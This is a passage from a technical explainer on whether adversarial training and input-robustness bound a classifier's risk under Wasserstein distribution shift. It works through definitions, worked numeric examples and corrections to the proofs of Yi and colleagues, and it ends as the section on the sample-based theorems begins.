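# Does robustness to small input changes improve performance under distribution shift? Wasserstein definitions, bounds and experiments

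## What do input-robustness and out-of-distribution risk mean?

People may use a machine-learning model on data that looks different from the data it learned from. A classifier that learned to recognise animals from sharp daylight photographs will later have to classify blurred photographs, dark ones and perhaps drawings. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and the data after the shift out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A separate line of research studies much smaller changes to a single image, often too faint for a person to notice, that cause a classifier to give the wrong answer.

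The central claim of *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (Yi, Hou and colleagues, 2021) is that a model whose loss barely changes when its training inputs change slightly will perform well on every distribution close enough to the training distribution. Adversarial training, which fits a model to deliberately altered inputs, produces such models, so it should improve performance on shifted data.

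### Loss, risk and excess risk

A loss function gives each prediction a number, which is larger when the prediction is worse. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training mostly uses a smoother loss, cross-entropy, which grows as the model puts less probability on the right label. Write $w$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}(w,(x,y))$ for its loss on input $x$ with label $y$. The risk of the model under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss:

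$$R_P(w)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\mathcal{L}(w,(x,y))\right].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is simply the error rate.

Each risk is defined with respect to a distribution. The training samples come from the training distribution $P_0$. The empirical distribution $P_n$ puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ samples, so $R_{P_n}(w)$ is the average training loss. Nobody can compute $R_{P_0}(w)$ exactly, because that would require exact knowledge of $P_0$ (*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021). Practitioners instead minimise $R_{P_n}(w)$, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or standard training, and then estimate $R_{P_0}(w)$ on held-out test samples.

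Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of its training images, 6% of fresh images from $P_0$ and 30% of images from a shifted distribution $Q$. The difference of 5 percentage points between training and test risk is the generalisation gap. The shift adds another 24 points:

$$R_Q-R_{P_n}=(R_{P_0}-R_{P_n})+(R_Q-R_{P_0}).$$

More samples from $P_0$ usually shrink the generalisation gap. They need not do anything for the 24 points.

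Excess risk is the risk minus the lowest achievable risk. If the best possible classifier would still mislabel 2% of images from $P_0$, because some are too blurred for anyone to recognise, the excess risk in this example is 4 percentage points. Sources define the term differently. The white paper subtracts the Bayes risk, the smallest risk of any predictor, while *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) subtracts the smallest risk within a chosen class of models. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "excess risk" is sometimes another name for the generalisation gap. Yi and colleagues define the excess risk on OOD data as the highest risk over the nearby distributions, with nothing subtracted. Their result that this quantity shrinks with more data and longer training is therefore about the whole loss, and it assumes that some setting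 of the parameters brings the loss on perturbed training inputs close to zero.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution over images and labels factors as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each image occurs and $p(y\mid x)$ is how likely each label is for that image. In a covariate shift, only $p(x)$ changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian.

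In a concept shift, $p(x)$ stays the same and $p(y\mid x)$ changes. For example, a website that sorts photographs into permitted and forbidden might change its rule on cigarettes. Users upload the same photographs as before, but the correct label for some of them is now different. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the extreme case, a two-class task in which the label probabilities swap, so the old and new tasks directly conflict. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes that no training method can prepare a model for arbitrary changes of this sort, because the training data contains no information about them.

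A correlation shift changes how often a label occurs with a feature that does not determine it. In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. If most men in the training set have dark hair, a model may learn to treat a male face as evidence of dark hair, and then mislabel blond men. Let $Z$ be the spurious feature, here gender. The distribution of $Z$ given the label changes, while the share of each label and the distribution of images given the label and $Z$ stay fixed. Yi, Wang and colleagues prove that a model can have the lowest possible risk and nearly perfect performance on the training distribution and still fail after such a shift. They also prove that if the model's output is independent of $Z$ given the label, its risk is the same under every correlation shift.

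These categories can overlap, and papers use the terms differently. If hair colour is clearly visible, a sudden increase in blond men changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y\mid x)$, so the correlation shift is also a covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes. *GeSS* (2023), a benchmark of scientific data, uses it only for a change in a causal relation and notes that other work applies it to statistical correlations, such as the one between colour and digit in a dataset of coloured handwritten digits.

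*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the new data include inputs outside the range of the training data. For example, if the training distribution contains no night photographs, it does not determine label probabilities for them, so there is nothing to compare the new labels with. Yi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that one rule assigns labels to all inputs, before and after the shift. Their theory therefore covers changes in the inputs but not a change in the website's rule on cigarettes.

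### Measuring a change to one image

A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of changes, one per pixel value. Two measures of its size are common in this subject. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$.

If a grey image has four pixels with brightness $(0.2,\,0.4,\,0.6,\,0.8)$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and we add $\delta=(0.1,\,-0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1)$, the change has an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$. Changing a single pixel by 0.2 gives the same $\ell_2$ norm but twice the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

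The two measures differ much more on real images. A picture from CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has $32\times32\times3=3072$ pixel values. In their main experiments on CIFAR10, Yi and colleagues limit changes to $2/12$ in the $\ell_2$ norm or $2/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the $\ell_2$ limit allows a single value to change by about 21 times as much as the $\ell_\infty$ limit does. But shifting every value by $2/255$, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.43, well over $2/12$, so neither set of permitted changes contains the other.

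### Adversarial training

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced the usual risk with a min-max problem:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\mathcal{L}(w,(x+\delta,y))\Big].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the permitted change to each image that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on these changed images. In practice, the expectation is an average over the training samples.

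Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks the inner problem in small steps. Despite the name, it climbs the loss. One step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(w,(x^t,y)))\big).$$

Each step computes how the loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies too far from the original image, the projection $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest permitted point. For the four-pixel image, suppose the gradient is $(0.5,\,-2,\,0.1,\,-0.3)$, the step $\alpha$ is 0.06 and the limit $r$ is 0.1. The method uses only the signs of the gradient, so the first step gives $(0.26,\,0.34,\,0.66,\,0.74)$. If the signs stay the same, a second step would move each pixel 0.12 from its starting value, but the projection reduces this to 0.1, giving $(0.3,\,0.3,\,0.7,\,0.7)$. A training step then updates $w$ on the altered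 image with its original label. The algorithm that Yi and colleagues analyse uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, so the second pixel would move furthest.

PGD is not generally guaranteed to find the worst change. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding it is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a very common kind of unit, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The evidence for PGD is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate local maxima with very similar losses. They concede that isolated, much worse points could exist, though gradient methods seem to have trouble reaching them. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks were still more than 89% accurate on handwritten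 digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR10.

Adversarial training is a procedure, while input-robustness is a property that a model may have however it came about. In the definition of Yi and colleagues, a model is input-robust with radius $r$ and tolerance $\epsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|_p\le r}|f(w,x+\delta)-f(w,x)|\Big]\le\epsilon,$$

where $f(w,x)$ is the loss at $x$, $p$ is 2 or $\infty$, and their theorems take the average over the training samples, $P=P_n$. Because it is an average, a few fragile images can hide among many stable ones: largest changes of 0, 0 and 0.6 on three samples give $\epsilon=0.2$. The property also does not make a model good. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image is perfectly input-robust, since no perturbation alters its output. Low risk needs a low loss on the unaltered images as well, and the adversarial objective contains both parts.

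### Measuring a change to a whole distribution

The Wasserstein distance measures the least movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose images have a single pixel, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 20. Under $P$, a third of the images have brightness 0, a third 4 and a third 8. Under $Q$, the values are 0, 5 and 11, with a third of the images at each. The plan with the least movement leaves the images at 0 in place, moves those at 4 to 5 and moves those at 8 to 11.

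| Move | Mass | Distance | Mass × distance | Mass × distance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 8 to 11 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

$W_1$ is the average displacement, $4/3\approx1.33$. $W_2$ is the root-mean-square displacement, $\sqrt{10/3}\approx1.83$. $W_\infty$ is the largest displacement, 3. A clumsier plan that sent 4 to 11 and 8 to 5 would have an average displacement of $10/3$, and the definition ignores it because it takes the least cost over all plans. In general, for finite $p$,

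$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\pi}\,\|u-v\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where each plan $\pi$ pairs points $u$ of $P$ with points $v$ of $Q$ and accounts for all the mass of both. For images of many pixels one must also choose the norm inside the formula, the ground metric.

The exponent $p$ determines how much weight $W_p$ gives to large movements of a small share of the mass. If 1% of the mass moves a distance of 10 and the rest doesn't move, then $W_1=0.1$, $W_2=1$ and $W_\infty=10$. A bound on $W_\infty$ limits how far every image can change, while a bound on $W_2$ allows a small fraction of images to change a lot.

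Total variation distance measures something else, the amount of mass that has to move at all:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\int|dP(x)-dQ(x)|.$$

Total variation distance ignores how far the mass moves. In the example it equals $2/3$, since two of the three points moved. If the values of $Q$ were 0, 4.01 and 8.01 instead, it would still be $2/3$, while $W_\infty$ would fall from 3 to 0.01. Brightening every photograph in a collection by an amount too small to see can raise the total variation distance to its maximum of 1. Replacing one photograph in a hundred with a cartoon raises it to at most 0.01, however little the cartoon resembles the photograph.

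Sinha and colleagues note that distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the original can include inputs that the original never produces, whereas the Kullback–Leibler and $\chi^2$ divergences work well only when the set of possible inputs stays fixed. This matters for blurred or noisy images, which are new points close to old ones. Chen and Xia use the transport plan to pair each old input with new ones, mostly near it, and compare the labels across the pairs. Concept shift then has a definite value even when the two sets of inputs do not overlap.

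### Why the claim is not obvious

Input-robustness is measured on a finite set of training images and small changes to them. Yi and colleagues define OOD risk as the highest risk over all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of $P_0$, which includes populations that nobody has sampled. Robustness should help if a shift moves every image by at most $r$, because each shifted image is then within $r$ of an original, and a loss that changes little that close to the originals cannot rise much on average. But most of those originals are not in the training set, and with 3072 pixel values per image, a new photograph may be far from every training image. Under $W_2$, some images may also move much further than $r$.

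Distribution shifts can be much larger than the input changes that adversarial training allows. Darkening a CIFAR10 picture by 0.3 at every pixel value, as a crude imitation of dusk, changes it by about 38 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit used in training and about 100 times the $\ell_2$ limit. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not useful for distributions as far apart as cartoons and photographs. A correlation shift can be just as large, because turning dark-haired men into blond ones means moving mass between pictures that differ in many pixels. Any benefit that adversarial training brings on shifts of this size must come from something other than the flat neighbourhoods in the argument.

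## How does a Wasserstein distance define out-of-distribution risk?

Users rarely know in advance how the data will shift, so Yi and colleagues judge a model by its performance on the worst distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of $P_0$.

### The definition

The Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around the training distribution is

$$B_{W_p}(P_0,r)=\{P:\;W_p(P_0,P)\le r\}.$$

The worst-case risk of a model is the supremum of $R_P(w)$ over this ball, meaning the smallest number that no risk in the ball exceeds. Yi and colleagues define the OOD generalisation error as the gap between the worst-case risk and the average training loss:

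$$\mathcal{E}(p,r)=\Big|\sup_{P\in B_{W_p}(P_0,r)}R_P(w)\;-\;R_{P_n}(w)\Big|.$$

The parameters $w$ are those of a trained model and stay fixed during the search over distributions. The exponent $p$ is 2 or $\infty$. Yi and colleagues assume that the loss lies between 0 and a constant $M$, so the supremum is finite.

At radius zero the ball contains only $P_0$, because the Wasserstein distance between two different distributions is never zero. The formula then reduces to $|R_{P_0}(w)-R_{P_n}(w)|$, the size of the ordinary generalisation gap. For a positive radius, the quantity inside the bars splits into two parts:

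$$\Big(\sup_{P}R_P(w)-R_{P_0}(w)\Big)+\Big(R_{P_0}(w)-R_{P_n}(w)\Big).$$

The left bracket is the extra risk from the shift, and it cannot be negative because $P_0$ itself lies in the ball. The earlier example had errors of 1%, 6% and 30%. If its $Q$ were the worst distribution in the ball, the OOD generalisation error would be 29 percentage points.

$\mathcal{E}$ measures the gap between worst-case and training loss, so a poor model can still have a small $\mathcal{E}$. For example, a classifier with 40% training error and 41% worst-case error has an OOD generalisation error of one percentage point. A low worst-case loss requires a low training loss as well as a small $\mathcal{E}$.

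The worst distribution also depends on the model. One classifier may do worst when images get darker and another when they get noisier, so their worst-case risks can come from different shifts. For any distribution $Q$ in the ball, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on $R_Q(w)$. A model with a higher bound can still do better on a given set of blurred photographs, so a result on one shifted test set can't show which model has the lower worst-case risk.

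### Under $W_\infty$, each input moves on its own

For $W_\infty$, the search over distributions reduces to a separate search around each input. Yi and colleagues prove that

$$\sup_{P:\,W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r}R_P(w)\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}f(w,x+\delta)\Big],$$

where $f(w,x)$ is the loss at $x$, as before. The proof shows that each side is at least as large as the other.

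We first show that the left side is at least as large as the right. Because $f$ is continuous and the permitted perturbations form a closed and bounded set, every input $x$ has a permitted perturbation $\delta^*(x)$ that makes the loss as high as possible. Let $P_r$ be the distribution obtained by moving every $x$ to $x+\delta^*(x)$. The risk under $P_r$ equals the right side of the equation. Pairing each $x$ with its moved copy is one possible transport plan from $P_0$ to $P_r$, and it moves no input further than $r$. Hence $W_\infty(P_0,P_r)\le r$, so $P_r$ lies in the ball and the worst-case risk is at least as high as the risk under $P_r$.

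Yi and colleagues write this last step using the mean displacement, which is not enough, since $W_\infty$ depends on the largest displacement. The step still holds because every displacement is at most $r$.

For the other direction, take any distribution $P$ in the ball. Some plan pairs inputs $x$ from $P_0$ with inputs $z$ from $P$ so that $\|z-x\|_\infty\le r$, except on pairs with total probability zero. Each $z$ is then a permitted perturbation of its partner $x$, so

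$$f(w,z)\le\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}f(w,x+\delta).$$

Averaging over the plan turns the left side into $R_P(w)$ and the right side into the expected loss under the worst perturbation. Since $P$ was any distribution in the ball, no distribution in the ball has a risk greater than that expected loss.

The right side of the equation is the objective of Mądry and colleagues. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit is therefore distributionally robust optimisation over a $W_\infty$ ball, except that practitioners average over the training samples instead of $P_0$. Subtracting $R_{P_0}(w)$ from both sides also gives

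$$\sup_{P}R_P(w)-R_{P_0}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\big(f(w,x+\delta)-f(w,x)\big)\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}\big|f(w,x+\delta)-f(w,x)\big|\Big].$$

The last expression is the model's input-robustness, averaged over $P_0$. If it equals 0.03 at radius $r$, no shift within $W_\infty$ distance $r$ can raise the risk by more than 0.03. So for $W_\infty$ the central claim is nearly a restatement of the definition, if we know the average over $P_0$. In practice we know only the average over $n$ samples, and we need a statistical argument to infer the average over $P_0$ from it.

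The inequality can be loose because input-robustness also counts decreases in the loss. If some perturbation could lower an image's loss from 2 to 0.5, the image contributes a value of 1.5 to the average, even if no perturbation can raise its loss.

### Under finite $p$, all inputs share one budget

A limit of $r$ on $W_2$ restricts only the mean squared displacement, which must not exceed $r^2$. More generally, a limit of $r$ on $W_p$ means that the mean of the $p$-th power of the displacement must not exceed $r^p$. A few images can then move much further than $r$, so the equation for $W_\infty$ no longer holds.

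A duality formula brings back the separate search around each input by putting a price $\gamma$ on movement:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_p(P_0,P)\le r}R_P(w)=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma r^p+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_0}\Big[\sup_z\big\{f(w,z)-\gamma\|z-x\|^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Sinha and colleagues state it for continuous losses and costs and credit it to Blanchet and Murthy. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) also cites a proof by Gao and Kleywegt.

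The inner supremum is the highest value, over all destinations $z$, of the loss at $z$ minus a penalty for moving the input there. An input stays put if no destination raises its loss by more than the penalty. The term $\gamma r^p$ is the penalty, at the current $\gamma$, for using all the movement that the radius $r$ allows.

Half of the formula has a short proof. Take any $P$ in the ball and a plan whose mean cost is at most $r^p$. Then for every price $\gamma\ge0$,

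$$R_P(w)=\mathbb{E}[f(w,z)]\le\mathbb{E}\big[f(w,z)-\gamma\|z-x\|^p\big]+\gamma r^p\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{z}\big\{f(w,z)-\gamma\|z-x\|^p\big\}\Big]+\gamma r^p.$$

Every penalty $\gamma$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The best $\gamma$ makes the bound exact, which is harder to prove and requires the cited theorems. If $\gamma$ is too low, inputs move further than $r$ allows, and if it is too high, the term $\gamma r^p$ overstates how much the allowed movement can raise the risk. The best $\gamma$ is also the rate at which the worst-case risk rises with $r^p$, wherever that rate exists. Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ in advance, instead of the radius, and train against the inner supremum.

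Sinha and colleagues define their Wasserstein distance without the final root, so with squared distances their radius $\rho$ corresponds to $r^2$. When Yi and colleagues quote the formula for $W_2$, they multiply the Lagrange multiplier by $r$, but under their own definition of the distance, the factor should be $r^2$.

### Four points and one budget

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) works out the formula for the 0-or-1 loss, counting points on the decision boundary as errors. For a correctly classified point at distance $d$ from the boundary, the inner supremum compares leaving the point in place, which gives 0, with moving it to the nearest boundary point, which adds 1 to the loss but incurs a penalty of $\gamma d^p$. The supremum is therefore $\max(0,\,1-\gamma d^p)$.

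When the training distribution consists of finitely many points, finding the worst case is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods. Each unit of mass that reaches the boundary adds the same amount of error, so moving the points nearest the boundary first, until the budget runs out, maximizes the error.

Suppose a classifier gets four equally weighted points right, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 from the boundary, and the radius is 0.2. Under $W_\infty$ each point can move up to 0.2, so the two nearest reach the boundary and the worst-case error is 50%. Under $W_2$ the average squared distance moved can be at most $0.2^2=0.04$, and under $W_1$ the average distance moved can be at most 0.2. Each point has a mass of 0.25, so moving all of it a distance $d$ adds $0.25d^2$ to the $W_2$ average or $0.25d$ to the $W_1$ average.

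| Distance | Mass moved, $W_\infty$ | Cost of whole point, $W_2$ | Mass moved, $W_2$ | Cost of whole point, $W_1$ | Mass moved, $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0100 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Worst-case error | 50% | | 61% | | 75% |

Under $W_1$, moving the three nearest points uses $0.025+0.05+0.125=0.2$, which is the whole budget. Under $W_2$, distances and the budget are squared, so the budget is $0.2^2=0.04$. Moving the two nearest points uses 0.0125 and leaves 0.0275. Moving all of the third point would take 0.0625, so only 44% of it can move, a mass of $0.0275/0.5^2=0.11$.

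The dual formula gives the same answer. Under $W_2$ the budget runs out partway through moving the third point's mass, so $\gamma$ must make the gain from moving that point equal the penalty: $1-\gamma\times0.25=0$, or $\gamma=4$. The budget term is then $4\times0.04=0.16$, the two nearest points contribute $\tfrac14(0.96+0.84)=0.45$, and the total is 0.61. Raising the budget from 0.04 to 0.05 would raise the worst-case error by four percentage points, to 65%.

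Splitting a point means that the input at distance 0.5, which made up 25% of the data, now appears unchanged in 14% of the data and is moved to the boundary in the other 11%. A rule that sends each input to a single destination cannot do this. Under such a rule, the budget of 0.04 is enough to move at most two points to the boundary, and the worst-case error would be 50%. Le and colleagues explain why at most one point needs splitting. The problem is a linear program with one constraint for the mass of each of the $N$ points and one for the budget, so it has an optimal solution with at most $N+1$ positive amounts of mass. Every point needs at least one of these amounts, so at most one point can have two.

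The example contradicts Yi and colleagues' lemma that a map with one destination per input always produces the worst distribution under $W_2$. They assume a continuous loss, but one that rises from 0 to 1 just before the boundary gives almost the same numbers. If $P_0$ spreads its mass smoothly instead of concentrating it on single points, the problem can disappear, because a map can send some of the inputs in a small region to the boundary and leave the others in place. The error can also be repaired, because Yi and colleagues use the map only to limit how much mass moves far, and the same limit holds for a plan that splits mass.

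### How the exponent changes the verdict

The exponents differ most at small radii. For the same four points:

| Radius | $W_\infty$ | $W_2$ | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 43.75% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 61% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 92.5% | 100% |

The worst-case error under $W_\infty$ stays at the original error until the radius $r$ reaches $\eta$, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest correctly classified point. Under $W_1$ it rises as soon as $r$ is positive, because even a small radius allows a little probability mass to move to the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that for small enough $r$, the worst-case error under $W_1$ is the original error plus $r/\eta$.

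The choice between $W_1$ and $W_\infty$ affects which classifier one should prefer. Suppose two classifiers get the same four points right, but the nearest point is 0.3 from the first classifier's decision boundary and 0.6 from the second's. With a radius of 0.05, both have zero worst-case error under $W_\infty$, while under $W_1$ their worst-case errors are about 16.7% and 8.3%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that for small radii, minimising the $W_1$ version selects the largest margin among the classifiers with the fewest training errors, while minimising the $W_\infty$ version does not favour any margin larger than the radius over another.

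Trained networks show similar differences. Le and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a common image network, that classified 84.59% of the unaltered CIFAR10 test images correctly. They searched for the worst distributions within a Wasserstein distance of $8/255$ of the test images, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm as the ground metric. The lowest accuracy they found was 55.54% under $W_\infty$, 25.19% under $W_2$ and 12.89% under $W_1$. The nearest input that a neural network misclassifies is hard to find, so the true worst-case accuracies may be lower.

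The way an attack allocates mass also affects the measured accuracy. When one existing attack under $W_2$ sent the full mass of each image to a single altered version, accuracy was 46.71%. When Le and colleagues collected more candidate images from the same attack and optimised the masses, accuracy fell to 31.42%. An attack that uses its budget inefficiently can therefore make a model look more robust under $W_2$ than it is.

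These comparisons use the same ground metric for every $p$, which guarantees $W_1\le W_2\le W_\infty$ and makes the ball grow as $p$ falls. Yi and colleagues change the metric along with the exponent, pairing $W_2$ with the $\ell_2$ norm and $W_\infty$ with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the ordering no longer holds. For example, adding $2/255$ to every pixel value of every CIFAR10 image is a shift of about 0.008 in their $W_\infty$ and about 0.43 in their $W_2$. A radius of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a different strength of shift under each distance.

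### The choice of loss

The definition works with any bounded loss, but worst-case error and worst-case cross-entropy can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten classes, and consider two models' predictions in a region around every test image that extends beyond the radius. One model gives probability 0.11 to the right label and about 0.099 to each of the others, so it classifies every input there correctly with a cross-entropy of $-\ln0.11\approx2.21$. The other gives 0.49 to the right label and 0.51 to a wrong one, so it gets every input wrong, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71.

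Le and colleagues prove more generally that a loss is guaranteed to rank all models in the same order as worst-case error only if it is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy does not have this form. Using their attacks, they also found pairs of trained CIFAR10 classifiers that ranked in opposite orders under cross-entropy and 0-1 loss.

A very low worst-case cross-entropy still limits the worst-case error. When a model misclassifies an input, it assigns the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that input is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$. Dividing the worst-case cross-entropy by $\ln2$ therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case error. A value of 0.069 guarantees at most 10% error, but a value of 0.71 gives no guarantee because the bound exceeds 100%.

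### A simpler bound from the slope of the loss

If the loss never changes faster than a fixed rate, a bound on the shift follows without any search for the worst distribution. Suppose

$$|f(w,u)-f(w,v)|\le K\|u-v\|\quad\text{for all inputs }u,v.$$

The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Take any transport plan $\pi$ between $P_0$ and a shifted distribution $Q$. Since $u$ has distribution $P_0$ and $v$ has distribution $Q$,

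$$|R_Q(w)-R_{P_0}(w)|=\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(w,v)-f(w,u)]\big|\le\mathbb{E}_\pi|f(w,v)-f(w,u)|\le K\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|u-v\|.$$

This holds for every plan, including the cheapest, and the mean displacement under the cheapest plan is $W_1$. So

$$|R_Q(w)-R_{P_0}(w)|\le K\,W_1(P_0,Q).$$

In the earlier example with one-pixel images, $W_1$ was $4/3$. If the loss changes by at most 0.05 per unit of brightness, the shift changes the risk by at most about 0.067. The dual formula gives the same upper bound when the penalty per unit of distance is $\gamma=K$. Moving an input then never raises its loss by more than the penalty, so leaving every input in place is optimal, and the worst-case risk over a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ is at most $R_{P_0}(w)+Kr$.

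The inequality is weak because $K$ is the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. If the loss rises by 5 per unit in one narrow strip and by 0.01 elsewhere, the bound uses 5, even if no data come near the strip. The 0-or-1 loss has no finite $K$ because it jumps at the decision boundary. Input-robustness avoids part of this problem because it averages over the inputs that occur and covers only a set distance around each.

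Researchers still use the inequality because it is easy to apply. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, apply it to in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. They bound how much the mean squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the best possible predictor can change when the inputs in the prompts come from a different distribution than in pre-training. The squared difference has bounded slope if both predictors do and their outputs stay within fixed limits. The change is then at most a constant times a $W_1$ distance between the old and new prompt distributions. When some shift is unavoidable, they suggest limiting how sharply the model's predictions change with its inputs. Their theorem covers only shifts in the inputs, with the mixture of tasks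 and the noise unchanged.

### What happens to the labels

Moving an image raises the question of which label it should have afterwards. Yi and colleagues move only inputs and hold the label rule fixed. In their notation,

$$f(w,x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(y\mid x)}\big[\mathcal{L}(w,(x,y))\big],$$

so an image that moves from $x$ to $z$ gets whatever label is correct at $z$. Sinha and colleagues instead move each image together with its label. They set the cost of moving $(x,y)$ to $(x',y')$ to

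$$c_x(x,x')+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\ne y'\},$$

which makes any change of label infinitely expensive. Ho-Nguyen and Wright and Le and colleagues do the same.

The two conventions agree as long as no movement changes the correct label, which is plausible when every pixel of a photograph changes by at most $2/255$. They can disagree completely when inputs lie close to the true border between classes. Suppose one-pixel images are "dark" below brightness 10 and "bright" from 10 upwards. Half of the training images have brightness 9.5, the other half 15, and the $W_\infty$ radius is 1. One classifier uses the correct threshold of 10, another a threshold of 12. Their worst-case errors are:

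| Convention | Threshold 10 | Threshold 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Label rule fixed (Yi and colleagues) | 0% | 50% |
| Label travels with the image (Sinha and colleagues) | 50% | 0% |

An image at 9.5 can move to 10.5. If the labeling rule stays fixed, its label changes to bright, and only the classifier with the higher threshold gets it wrong. If the image keeps its old label, the perfect classifier counts as wrong for calling it bright.

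The fixed rule seems more sensible, but computing the resulting risk requires knowing the correct label of every possible image. In practice, adversarial training follows the other convention and keeps the original label on each altered image. The theorems of Yi and colleagues apply to adversarial training only where the correct label does not change within the permitted movement. This condition is harder to guarantee under $W_2$, where a few images can move much further than $r$. Under a fixed label rule, the classifier that answers "cat" to every image is likewise perfectly input-robust only if no permitted perturbation turns a cat into something else.

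Yi and colleagues also assume that the loss is continuous in the input. With a sharp rule such as the brightness threshold, the correct label jumps at the border, and so does the loss of most classifiers. The assumption therefore fits data where empty space separates the classes, or where the label becomes gradually more uncertain near the border.

Both conventions exclude the website's new rule on cigarettes. One assumes that the label rule is fixed, and the other moves labels with their images and assigns an infinite distance to changing "permitted" into "forbidden". A fixed rule also makes it impossible for two groups of images to swap labels. If labels move with images, the distance for this swap is finite, because each group can be moved to the other's position with its labels unchanged, but it is large when the photographs are unlike.

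The two ways of treating labels also give different distances when class shares change, for example when a collection goes from half cats and half dogs to 60% cats and 40% dogs. If each image keeps its label as it moves, the new distribution is infinitely far away, because 10% of the labels would have to change. If a fixed rule assigns labels to images, 10% of the mass has to move from dog pictures to cat pictures. When every dog picture is at least 10 away from every cat picture in the $\ell_2$ norm, this makes $W_2$ at least $\sqrt{0.1\times10^2}\approx3.2$, about 19 times the $\ell_2$ limit in the main CIFAR10 experiments of Yi and colleagues.

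## Does robustness on the training samples bound the worst-case risk?

Under $W_\infty$, a shift of size $r$ can raise a model's risk by at most the model's input-robustness averaged over $P_0$, but a developer can measure this robustness only around the $n$ training images. Yi and colleagues prove two theorems that bound the worst-case risk using this measurement and an extra term for the error from estimating $P_0$ with a sample. Their proofs contain errors, most of which are easy to repair. For photographs, however, the extra term is so large that the theorems guarantee nothing.

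### The two theorems

Let $d_0$ be the number of values in an input, and let $D$ be the largest $\ell_1$ distance (the sum of absolute differences over all pixel values) between two inputs from $P_0$. Let $M$ be the largest possible loss. The bound may fail with probability $\theta$.

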